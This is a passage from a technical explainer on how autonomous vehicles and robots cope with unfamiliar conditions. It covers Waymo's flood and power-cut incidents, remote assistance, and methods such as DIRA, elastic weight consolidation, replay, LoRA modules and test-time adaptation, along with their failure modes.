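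A developer can also use outside information to judge how likely an alarm is to be real. If a storm warning means that 1 scene in 100 is unfamiliar, 16 per cent of the original detector's alarms are real. That might justify slowing down, even if not stopping.

Benchmark results do not reliably predict how well a detector will protect a vehicle. Sinha and colleagues point out that some missed objects matter far more than others. For example, a delivery drone that misses an unfamiliar bird far away is in much less danger than one that misses a nearby tree. The outcome in service also depends as much on how the vehicle responds as on the detector, as Waymo's experience with water and dark traffic lights illustrates.

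### Slowing, stopping and simpler controllers

Slowing down is the mildest response. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter and gives its sensors more time. Slowing down also delays the traffic behind, and it does not help if the car still fails to avoid the hazard.

Stopping suits a robot in a warehouse better than a car on a freeway or a level crossing. Even on a city street, a stopped car can block other people. In early May 2026 a Waymo car in Austin held up traffic because of water on the road, although witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. A drone cannot hover indefinitely, because its battery will run out. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that lands when its object detector becomes unreliable, and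 comes down on a busy road because it can no longer sense its surroundings well.

The system can instead hand over to a simpler controller that doesn't depend on the doubtful classifier. A car might follow its lane slowly and brake for anything solid that the lidar detects. Such a controller may be too crude to get the car through roadworks, and its safety has to be shown separately. If it uses the same sensors as the classifier, both may fail at the same time. According to Sinha and colleagues, there has been little study of how to prove that monitors and fallbacks work together in a complex system. The choice is easier for some robots because doing nothing causes little harm. For example, a household arm can leave a dish unwashed if it does not recognise it.

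### Flooded roads and the narrower ODD

A developer can also narrow the ODD for the whole fleet, so that vehicles avoid conditions they handle badly. Waymo did this after a flood in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, when one of its cars detected water on the road but only slowed down, and the water swept the empty car away.

On the same day, Waymo barred its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall (26E026). Such restrictions are quick to impose because they don't require a new model.

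Even with the restrictions, another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and Waymo paused service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The opposite error caused trouble on 18 November, when Waymo cars stopped in or near floodwater during heavy rain in San Francisco and blocked traffic. The company suspended service there at about 11 a.m. The depth of water is hard to judge from its surface, so if the software treats more puddles as impassable, fewer cars will enter floods but more will block streets that are safe to use.

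Before the next storms arrived, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November without saying when it would return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). San Francisco's mayor welcomed the decision, as he was asking residents to avoid unnecessary travel.

When Waymo filed the flood recall, it told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. The Los Angeles Times report on the November storms mentions only the tighter weather limits and Waymo's earlier statement that it was working on further software safeguards, so it is unclear whether Waymo has since introduced a final remedy.

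When a company narrows the ODD, it loses trips and leaves customers without transport. Some will travel with human drivers instead. In the cities compared earlier, human drivers had far more injury crashes per mile than Waymo, though that comparison may not hold in a storm. Narrowing the ODD also works only for conditions that the developer can name and predict. A weather forecast can warn of floods, but not of a worker around the next corner with a stop sign on a pole.

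### Asking a human

For surprises like that, robotaxi companies rely on remote assistance. Koopman thinks that robotaxis are not yet viable for general use without it, except within very tight limits. In his view, its safety depends on four conditions:

1. The vehicle has to recognise when it needs help. This is difficult because classifiers tend to be overconfident about the cases they have not learned.
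2. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean looking back at earlier events. A live picture of a person lying in the road does not show whether the car hit them or they tripped.
3. The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the vehicle remotely.
4. Assistants must rarely make dangerous mistakes, because the vehicle may have no way to correct them. If a car cannot tell whether a light is red and the assistant wrongly answers that it is green, the car will drive through it. Koopman therefore wants companies to train, qualify and monitor their assistants.

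The fourth condition failed in January 2026, when an assistant did not identify a school bus. Koopman attributes every autonomous-vehicle incident in the news to a failure of one of the four conditions. This claim is hard to disprove because any mistake the software makes alone can count as a failure to ask for help. The first condition also brings back the base-rate problem. Requesting help at every alarm would overwhelm the assistants, but a car that seldom asks will sometimes act alone when it should not.

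Koopman also asks whether a company can operate with few enough assistants to make a profit. That depends on whether requests for help arrive separately or all at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

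The system coped at first, and over the day Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and assistants took longer to reply. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some because of ordinary traffic or other causes. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, a total of 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this probably counts stops, since Waymo had only 829 vehicles there.

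SFCTA reports that at least three cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Stopping is meant to be the safe response, but here it created a hazard for people outside the cars.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose that 800 cars each need help once every two hours, which makes 400 requests an hour. Twenty assistants who each spend two minutes on a request can answer 600 an hour, so cars seldom wait long. In a power cut, each moving car needs help twice an hour. The 800 cars begin by sending 1,600 requests an hour, more than the assistants can answer, so the queue grows until only 300 cars are moving. The other 500 are stopped, each waiting about 50 minutes for help. To keep up, the company would need about 54 assistants, most of whom would have little to do on a normal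 day.

Robotaxis can also block one another, as some did that day, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Assistants may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stranded in the streets.

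The cars generally recognised the dark signals, so misclassification does not seem to have been the main problem. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The domain had changed for hundreds of vehicles at once, but Waymo had organised its help for vehicles that get into difficulty one at a time. It is hard to say how short of staff Waymo was, because its representatives declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how many remote operators it has for each vehicle.

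Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can step in sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information about why the lights are dark, so they need to request confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but humans will check fewer of the crossings.

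## How can a classifier adapt from a few labelled examples?

Slowing down or asking for help doesn't change a car's classifier, so the car will probably repeat the mistake when the same conditions return. In-operation adaptation is meant to correct the classifier on board the car. Ghobrial and colleagues distinguish three stages: detection, labelling and retraining. The detectors already described could handle the first, though with many false alarms. DIRA deals with retraining, where the main difficulty is that a few new examples can easily make a classifier worse.

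### Why a few examples can do damage

If the training examples all come from the new domain, training can overwrite the parameters that the classifier needs for the old domain, because the loss doesn't measure errors there.

In the earlier fog example, the classifier labels a shape as a pedestrian if its contrast reading is above 1. Suppose the car obtains two labelled shapes in fog, a pedestrian with a reading of 0.2 and a post with a reading of −1.5. Any threshold between these readings classifies both correctly, and training might set the threshold halfway, at −0.65. The average error in fog then falls from 26 to 21 per cent, although a threshold of 0 would have reduced it to 16. In clear air the error rises from 16 to 37 per cent, because the classifier now labels 74 per cent of posts and shadows as pedestrians.

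The classifier has lost its ability to work in clear air. It has also overfitted, so it works better on the two samples than on fog in general. Most researchers use "catastrophic forgetting" for the loss of earlier ability, but Ghobrial and colleagues use it mainly for the overfitting.

No single threshold is ideal in both clear air and fog, but a large network has millions of parameters, and many different settings of them perform equally well on the old data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, therefore argue that a setting that works on the new data probably lies close to the original one. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), searches for such a setting without reusing the old data.

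### Elastic weight consolidation

Training can be understood as a search for the most probable parameters θ, given the data. If A is the old data and B the new, and the two are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

−log p(θ | A, B) = −log p(B | θ) − log p(θ | A) + constant

The term −log p(B | θ) is the ordinary loss on the new samples. The term −log p(θ | A) contains everything the old data imply about the parameters, but the vehicle cannot calculate it without those data. EWC replaces it with an approximation around θ₀, the parameters of the original model. For a single weight, the start of the Taylor series is:

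−log p(θ | A) ≈ constant + slope · (θ − θ₀) + ½ · curvature · (θ − θ₀)²

If the original training reached a minimum, the slope there is zero and only the curvature matters. A network also has a curvature term for every pair of weights, which would be far too many to store, so EWC keeps one number per weight, F. The loss that the retraining minimises is then:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

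Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that hold the weights near their old values, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. A larger λ makes all the springs stiffer.

F is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, developers calculate how steeply the log-probability of the correct class changes with each weight for each old example, square those slopes and average the squares over the examples. Near a minimum, F approximates the curvature of the loss, and it takes little compute because it requires only first derivatives.

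Ghobrial and colleagues state that this derivation assumes that the original training reached a minimum and that the old dataset is large enough for the average to approximate the curvature. The approximation also becomes less reliable as the weights move away from θ₀.

As an example of the penalty's effect, suppose a weight θ has an old optimum of 0 and a new optimum of 1, the new loss is ½(θ − 1)², and λ is 1. The total loss is then ½(θ − 1)² + ½Fθ², which is lowest at θ = 1/(1 + F). A weight that is important to the old domain, with F = 9, moves only to 0.1, while an unimportant one, with F = 0.1, moves to about 0.91.

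Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, creating each new task by applying the same new shuffle of pixels to every image. A network trained with no penalty rapidly lost accuracy on the earlier task. When they gave every weight the same penalty, the network kept more of the old task but could not learn the new one properly. With EWC, it did well on both. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found much less forgetting with EWC but slightly slower learning.

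### Problems with measuring importance

The usual way of calculating F has a flaw that affects well-trained classifiers most. In a network's last layer, an example contributes to F for the correct class in proportion to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives that class. An example with p = 0.6 therefore counts 1,600 times as much as one with p = 0.99, other things being equal. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) points out that later training can still make the model forget the examples it fits well. This is in tension with the assumption that the original training reached a minimum, because the better the model fits the old data, the less F protects it.

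Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, propose reversing the sign of the class scores when calculating F, so that confident correct answers count heavily. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, recommends calculating F exactly, by averaging over every class the model might have answered, weighted by its probability. In van de Ven's test on small photographs split into five tasks, a network with no protection reached 69.5 per cent accuracy. EWC reached 83.3 per cent with the usual F, 84.9 per cent with the exact F, and 84.6 per cent with the exact F calculated from only 500 images per task. The best value of λ can differ by orders of magnitude between versions of F, so developers cannot simply copy it from another paper.

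EWC may also be poorly suited to domain shift. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tests it only on sequences of separate tasks, because earlier research had found that it performs poorly when the classes stay the same and the domain changes, which is the situation DIRA addresses. DIRA may avoid part of the problem because it never has to preserve a long series of domains.

### How DIRA works

DIRA applies EWC in the following steps:

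1. Before release, the developer trains the original model, calculates F from the full training set, and stores both on the vehicle.
2. When the domain changes, the vehicle collects a few labelled samples.
3. It loads the original model, even if it has already adapted to some other domain.
4. It trains for 10 epochs, or passes through the samples, using the new loss plus the EWC penalty.

A small network needs only modest storage. ResNet-18, one of the networks in the experiments, has about 12 million parameters, so the model and F each take up roughly 47 megabytes. Restarting from the original satisfies the assumption about a minimum and stops errors from building up over successive adaptations, but the vehicle also discards what it has learned. A car that adapts to fog and then to snow has to adapt to fog again when the fog returns, unless it has saved a copy of the fog model.

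The vehicle also needs suitable values for λ and the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. Ghobrial and Eder (2023), in *On Self-Supervised Dynamic Incremental Regularised Adaptation*, describe a version that tries several combinations and keeps the one with the highest score:

score = accuracy on the new samples + 10 × accuracy on old test images

A combination that gains nine points on the new samples but loses one on the old images therefore scores lower than no change. Accuracy on the new samples also overstates how well the model has adapted, because it has just trained on them. Computing the score requires the vehicle to store labelled images from the original domain. If it has room for those, it could equally store old training images and include them in the retraining.

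The update rule printed in the DIRA paper contains an apparent mistake. The objective correctly adds the penalty to the new loss, but the rule reads, in words:

new weights = old weights − η · (gradient of new loss − gradient of penalty)

The second minus sign should be a plus. As printed, the rule pushes weights away from their original values, with the strongest push on the most important ones. In the example above, the weight with F = 9 would move away from 0 without limit instead of settling at 0.1, and the weight with F = 0.1 would settle at 1.11, beyond the new optimum. Ghobrial and Eder repeat the minus sign in their later paper. The sign is probably a misprint, but anyone implementing DIRA from the formula should correct it.

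### What DIRA achieved

Ghobrial and colleagues tested DIRA on ImageNet-C and on CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C, which apply the same kinds of artificial corruption to much smaller images. The figures below are accuracies averaged over 15 corruptions at the highest of five severity levels, with 100 labelled samples for each corruption.

| Benchmark | Classes | Original model | After DIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
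| CIFAR-10C | 10 | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100C | 100 | 31.4% | 45.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 13.8% | 24.7% |

These are large gains from so few images. On ImageNet-C, 100 samples can include at most a tenth of the classes, so the network must mostly have learned to cope with the corruption rather than to recognise particular objects. The gains varied widely on CIFAR-10C, where accuracy rose from 19.2 to 60.2 per cent on low-contrast images and from 50.0 to 72.6 per cent in fog, but only from 73.3 to 77.4 per cent in snow. Accuracy fell very slightly on JPEG-compressed images.

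EWC may not account for most of the improvement. Ghobrial and colleagues also retrained the CIFAR-10 network without the EWC penalty. At a common learning rate of 0.01, the network did no better than the original, however many samples it received. At a much lower rate, it improved steadily. DIRA did better than this simpler method with fewer than 10 samples, but the difference disappeared as the number grew. With 100 samples, much of the gain probably comes from correct labels and a low learning rate.

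Labels also gave only a modest advantage over methods that do not use them. Three such methods scored between 16.4 and 22.7 per cent on ImageNet-C, and at least one of them beat DIRA on seven of the 15 corruptions.

After adaptation, the network still misclassified three quarters of the ImageNet-C images. The published tables give accuracy only on corrupted images, so they do not show how much accuracy the network lost on clean ones. Ghobrial and colleagues chose λ and the learning rate by trial on the same benchmarks, which may have inflated the results. They ran the experiments on a laptop and a desktop computer, using synthetic corruptions and supplying the correct labels, and did not test the method on a vehicle.

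### Where could the labels come from?

A vehicle in operation does not have correct labels for the images it records. Remote staff could supply them, since robotaxi companies already employ people to assist cars remotely. But Ghobrial and Eder warn that waiting for a human causes delay and that the cost becomes a bottleneck at scale. At 10 seconds per image, one person can label 100 images in about 17 minutes. If 4,000 cars meet the same fog and each needs its own 100 labels, the work takes about 1,100 hours. The effort then grows with the fleet, which is the problem adaptation was supposed to avoid. Cars could share one set of labels, but then the developer might as well retrain a single model and send it to all of them.

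People also make labelling mistakes, and each mistake matters more when there are few examples. With only 10 examples, one wrong label affects a tenth of the training data. The remote assistant in Austin who misidentified a stopped school bus would have supplied a wrong label for the kind of object the car most needed to recognise.

Other sensors and maps could provide labels without a human. Lidar can show that something is solid, as tall as a person and moving, but not necessarily that it is a construction worker rather than a cyclist. A map can label a permanent stop sign, but not a pedestrian or a sign that a worker is holding.

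A car could also wait until it is closer to an object before labelling it. If it recognises a pedestrian at 10 metres, it can label the earlier images in which the same person was a distant blur. This should work well for fog. It would fail for the yellow vest if the classifier mistakes the worker for a road sign at every distance, because the car would train on its own error. Labels are generally easiest to get for objects the system can already recognise in some other way.

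A larger model can label images for a smaller one. Nae, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning on the Fly*, used a large vision-language system to draw boxes around objects in 14,400 frames of indoor drone video. Human reviewers accepted 98.6 per cent of the frames without changes. However, the frames came from a controlled laboratory, where two drones flew in circles around classroom objects. The large model could also mislabel objects in an unfamiliar domain. Ghobrial, Asgari and Eder, in *Trustworthy Adaptation of DNN Classifiers*, include automatic label correction in their plan for adaptation, but only as a concept.

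Without labels, a system also cannot measure whether its retraining worked. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype for the US Navy, which wants to track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers. In place of accuracy, the prototype uses signs such as the classifiers' confidence. It retrains a spare set of weights and puts it into use only if it passes preset checks and, optionally, a human approves. In tests on rotated digits, retraining helped when the angle changed slowly but made little difference when it changed quickly.

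### Keeping old examples on board

In replay, a vehicle stores some of the old examples and mixes them with the new ones, instead of summarising the old data in F. Replay makes no assumption about the shape of the loss, but it takes up memory, and the result depends on which examples the vehicle keeps.

Nae and colleagues compared ways of choosing which earlier images to replay. A small detector learned five classes in turn: three types of ground vehicle, then drones, then people. When replay could use only 5 per cent of the earlier images, choosing them at random gave an average detection score of 61 out of 100. Choosing images on which the detector had got worse since learning them gave 83. With 50 per cent, both methods scored about 88. The experiment tested new classes rather than new conditions, and each class had far more training images than DIRA would use. Nae and colleagues also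 report that the detector takes about 0.2 seconds to process an image on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, but this doesn't include training time.

*Latent Replay Detection* (2026) reduces the memory needed by storing compressed versions of the network's internal features instead of whole images. Its detector runs on microcontrollers, the tiny chips found in household appliances. Training still happens beforehand on a graphics processor, because calculating how to change each weight takes more memory than the chips have. The paper describes learning entirely on the device as an open problem.

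*Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) describes a form of replay for models that predict how nearby vehicles will move. It penalises the new model when its outputs on stored samples differ from the old model's. This protects the model's behaviour rather than its weights, but it also preserves the old model's mistakes on those samples. The paper notes that such a penalty leaves out the stored correct answers, which are important information.

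### Training a small added module

Another approach freezes the original network and trains only a small module added to it. A common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If a layer multiplies its input by a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, LoRA leaves those million weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, 1,000 by 16 and 16 by 1,000, which together contain only 32,000 weights. The vehicle can restore the original classifier exactly by removing the module.

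However, freezing the original weights does not by itself prevent forgetting, because the module can change the output for any input while it is active. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* reports that driving models adapted with LoRA forgot less than fully retrained ones but also learned the driving task less well.

Li and colleagues found that training a small module can do more harm than full retraining. Their second planner, Diffusion Planner, scored 0.82 in simulation before any updates. After seven groups of new scenes, it scored 0.54 when training changed all its weights and 0.32 when training changed a module with 0.6 per cent as many parameters. Replay prevented this loss. When the groups came in the reverse order, the module without replay scored 0.78 and full retraining scored 0.68, so a developer who tested one order could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The updates used hundreds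 of thousands of samples and ran offline rather than on a vehicle.

A system can also keep a separate module for each domain, so that learning a new domain does not overwrite what it learned about earlier ones. A car could then reload its fog module whenever fog returned. *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) illustrates the problem this avoids with an earlier method that shares one set of added parameters across all domains. That method's accuracy averaged 71.3 per cent just after it had learned each domain, but 50.6 per cent after it had learned the last.

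The car must then choose which module to use. In *Remembering by Reconstructing*, Swinnen and Tuytelaars (2026) also train each module to fill in hidden parts of images from its own domain. In operation, the system looks for the module that does this best on the current video. The method suits video because neighbouring frames are alike and conditions usually change gradually. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two main approaches by applying penalties like EWC's to low-rank modules.

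Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, have gone furthest towards learning on the robot itself. Their system freezes its networks after the laboratory stage and keeps a separate memory of skills. When a robot tries a slightly unfamiliar version of a task, such as a known grasp with the object further away, the system checks the outcome and stores the case if the robot succeeded, without a human label or a training step. They tested it on five kinds of robot, including a quadrotor and an off-road vehicle. On a stream of such variations, the share of successful actions rose from 74.0 to 87.9 per cent. In a simulated series of tasks, performance on earlier tasks fell by 0.5 points, compared with 11.4 for LoRA.

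A robot can often detect whether it has picked up a cup, but a car cannot confirm what an object was by passing it safely. A car that missed the worker in the yellow vest would have no success to store, and Singh and colleagues leave learning from detected failures outside the scope of their paper.

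## Can a classifier adapt without labels?

DIRA needs correct labels, which a vehicle in operation rarely has. Ghobrial and colleagues suggest that a single stage of self-supervised or unsupervised retraining could replace the separate labelling and retraining steps, but they leave this to future work. Other researchers have developed such methods, called test-time adaptation, which adapt a deployed model using only unlabelled inputs.

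Unlabelled inputs contain useful information. If every image has become paler, a classifier can measure the change without knowing what any image shows. But it cannot tell from the images alone which of its answers are right, so each method of adapting without labels has to assume something about how inputs relate to classes.

### Recomputing the averages

In the fog example, every contrast reading falls by 1, and the error rises from 16 to 26 per cent. Suppose the classifier subtracts the average of recent readings from each new one and compares the result with 0. In clear air the average is 1, so this is the same as using a threshold of 1 on the raw readings. In fog the average falls to 0, so the threshold on the raw readings also falls to 0, which is the best threshold for fog, and the error returns to 16 per cent.

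Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which do something similar to each internal feature x:

output = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. Normally μ and σ keep their values from the training data. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation recomputes them from the current batch of inputs and changes nothing else.

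Adaptation without labels can work very well. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested it on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10C. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points on average, and from 56.5 to 79.6 per cent at the highest severity. DIRA gained less on the same benchmark, with a different network and 100 labelled images per corruption. However, each of the three methods that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild conditions, such as light fog or a slight change in brightness, where the original model was already at least 90 per cent accurate.

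Recentring assumes that the mix of classes has not changed. Suppose there is no fog, but a crowd is leaving a stadium, so 90 per cent of the upright shapes are pedestrians. The average reading is now 1.8, and recentring moves the effective threshold from 1 to 1.8. The classifier then misses 42 per cent of pedestrians instead of 16. The threshold should have moved down to about −0.1, because an ambiguous shape is now much more likely to be a person. From the average alone, the system cannot distinguish a crowd from a change in the light that raises every reading by 0.8.

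A vehicle will often be in this position, because consecutive frames show the same street. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) used real images of fog, night, rain and snow to test a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Recomputing the statistics lowered its score from 56.7 to 52.0 out of 100. The paper attributes part of the drop to the network having only one batch normalisation layer.

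### Making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjust γ and β, so that the model's predictions become more confident. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities p_c:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

This is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. After each batch, Tent takes one step that lowers the average entropy, where η is the learning rate:

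γ ← γ − η · ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η · ∂H/∂β

Tent is based on the idea that confident predictions are more often correct than uncertain ones. Its error on ImageNet-C was 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for recomputing the normalisation statistics alone.

But H does not depend on the correct label. With two classes, let z be the log-odds that a shape is a pedestrian and p the corresponding probability. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z · p(1 − p), so a step that lowers the entropy moves z further from zero, whether z is positive or negative. If the model gives a post an 80 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, the update raises that figure. With a single image, Tent could give all the probability to the class that is already most likely, so it updates on a batch of images that share the same γ and β.

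Sharing parameters helps when the classes form separate clusters, because the average entropy is then lowest with the decision boundary in the gap between them. If the two groups in the fog example were six standard deviations apart, lowering the entropy would move a slightly misplaced threshold back into the gap. But they are only two apart and overlap so much that readings are most common at the midpoint. The midpoint in fog is 0 and the old threshold is 1, so without recentring, lowering the entropy moves the threshold further up, away from the most common readings. At a threshold of 2 the classifier misses 84 per cent of pedestrians, and at 3 it misses 98 per cent. Eventually it confidently classifies everything as not a pedestrian. Recentring first would put the threshold at the midpoint, but lowering the entropy on a batch with a few extra posts could still move it upwards.

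Tent also failed when Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Before adaptation, the model misclassified 71.3 per cent of the photographs, so most of the answers that Tent reinforced were wrong, and the error rose to 79.8 per cent.

One remedy is to learn only from images on which the model is fairly certain. EATA, a later method, does this and also skips images that resemble earlier ones. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, its accuracy differed from that of recomputing the statistics alone by an average of only 0.09 points, so the filtering apparently removed most of the adaptation along with the risk.

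### Training on a self-made task

A model can also train on a task whose answers it can generate itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, turn each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have the network predict the angle. The network has shared early layers, followed by one branch that names the object and another that predicts the rotation. When a new image x arrives, the system updates the shared layers and then classifies x with the unchanged object branch:

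θ_shared ← θ_shared − η · ∇L_rotation(x)

Training on the rotation task during operation helps if the same change also improves classification, which requires the gradients of the two losses to point in broadly the same direction. Sun and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient for a simple class of models, given a small enough step. They then tested real networks on 75 sets of corrupted images and measured how strongly the agreement between the gradients correlated with the reduction in error. The correlation was 0.93 when the system discarded its changes after each image and 0.89 when it kept them.

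How much test-time training helps depends on the extra task. When the task was to predict how an image had been rotated, accuracy on video frames rose from 15.5 to 22.4 per cent for dogs but stayed at 70.2 per cent for airplanes. Many of the airplane images had black margins that revealed the rotation, and an airplane in an empty sky has no obvious right way up. Images from a drone's downward-facing camera would probably also have no obvious right way up. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) uses a different task, in which the network reconstructs hidden parts of the image. The developer has to build either task into the original training and cannot simply add it to a finished classifier.

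### Following a slowly changing teacher

CoTTA, the method that Wang, Fink and colleagues propose, keeps two copies of the network. The teacher produces class probabilities p′, and the student trains to match them by minimising −Σ p′_c log p_c. The teacher then moves a small step towards the student:

θ_teacher ← α · θ_teacher + (1 − α) · θ_student

With α at 0.999, a common choice, one bad batch hardly affects the teacher. When the original model has low confidence in its prediction for an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over many altered copies of that image. After every update, CoTTA also resets a randomly chosen 1 per cent of the student's weights to their original values.

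When the corruptions in CIFAR-10C followed one another, CoTTA's error was 16.2 per cent, against 20.7 for Tent and 43.5 with no adaptation. On the street scenes, which cycled ten times through fog, night, rain and snow, Tent's score at night fell from 40.2 in the first round to 29.8 in the last, while CoTTA's stayed at about 41.

The moving average slows the spread of errors but does not stop it. When the teacher gives a wrong answer, the student learns it, the teacher absorbs part of the student's mistake, and its next answers are slightly worse. The original model's share of the teacher is also multiplied by α at every step. If a car made ten updates a second, that share would be 37 per cent after 100 seconds and less than 0.01 per cent after 17 minutes. CoTTA's random resets only partly counteract this.

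*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect over 20 passes through the same corrupted ImageNet images. A student trained only to agree with a teacher whose weights kept changing averaged 27.3 per cent accuracy over a single pass, compared with 18.0 per cent for the unadapted model, but only 7.9 per cent over all 20. With the teacher frozen at its original weights, the student averaged 31.3 per cent over the 20 passes. A frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but they do not grow. The student can do better than its teacher because the two receive differently altered versions of each image.

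Freezing the teacher can lower accuracy. In one setting, the full CoTTA method reached 52.8 per cent over 20 passes with a moving teacher but only 35.4 per cent with a frozen one. However, the higher result depended heavily on batch size and learning rate. On the same images, CoTTA fell to 3.8 per cent with batches of 10 images instead of 64, and to 4.1 per cent with a learning rate ten times higher. A developer cannot tune these settings for an unforeseen domain without labels from it.

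### Collapse over long runs

A model that keeps learning from its own mistakes can start assigning almost every input to a few classes. Researchers call this collapse, though many also use the word for any adapted model that does worse than the original. Early tests were too short to show the problem. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than no adaptation. On streams of medium difficulty, the unadapted network was right 17.3 per cent of the time, CoTTA 7.7 per cent and Tent 1.4 per cent. Recomputing the statistics alone scored 27.9 per cent, since it starts afresh with every batch and errors don't accumulate. EATA, the exception, scored 35.4 per cent, but it also did worse than the unadapted model when they used a vision transformer,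 a newer type of network.

The paper's own method, RDumb, restores the original model every 1,000 steps. It scored 38.9 per cent, outperforming the more elaborate safeguards.

Newer methods still collapse. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) used the same kind of streams. On the easy streams with the older network, PALM (2025) scored 1.6 per cent, compared with 33.9 per cent for the unadapted model. The table shows accuracy with a vision transformer. ROID (2024) continually blends the adapted weights with the original ones, and REM (2025) is another method designed for changing domains.

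| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| REM | 66.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
| ROID | 60.9% | 52.2% | 14.3% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 60.6% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| ROID with Lim and colleagues' resets | 61.5% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

REM performed best of these on the easy and medium streams, so a developer who tested only in moderate conditions would have chosen it. On the hard streams it performed worst, and its results varied greatly between runs.

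Lim and colleagues reset the model only when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they were recently, and they reset the last layers first because errors tend to begin there. They acknowledge that without labels a system cannot distinguish skewed predictions caused by collapse from those caused by skewed inputs. A crowd outside a stadium could therefore trigger an unnecessary reset. In their tests, some unnecessary resets improved accuracy.

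Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse over 256 batches, but the streams in *RDumb* were much longer, at about 117,000 batches. All the networks in these studies also predate the large pretrained vision models discussed earlier, which might behave differently.

### Checking updates against the car's own motion

A vehicle has one source of feedback that an image classifier lacks, because it can measure where it went. Fang and colleagues use this in P²-TTA, their adaptation method for driving models. At each frame it does the following:

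1. It adds the entropy of the model's perception outputs to a motion error. This is the squared distance between the car's present position and the position that the model plans for this moment when given the previous frame.
2. It takes one step to reduce this sum, changing only the scales and shifts in selected normalisation layers.
3. It limits each changed value to within 0.005 of a moving average of its past values.
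4. It recalculates the motion error with the new values, and restores the old ones unless the error has fallen.

The method changes only about 0.011% of a network's parameters on average. In UniAD, the largest model, it changes 30,208 of 132 million. An update takes 19.9 milliseconds on average and 47 milliseconds for UniAD, but Fang and colleagues ran their experiments on data-centre processors rather than a vehicle's computer.

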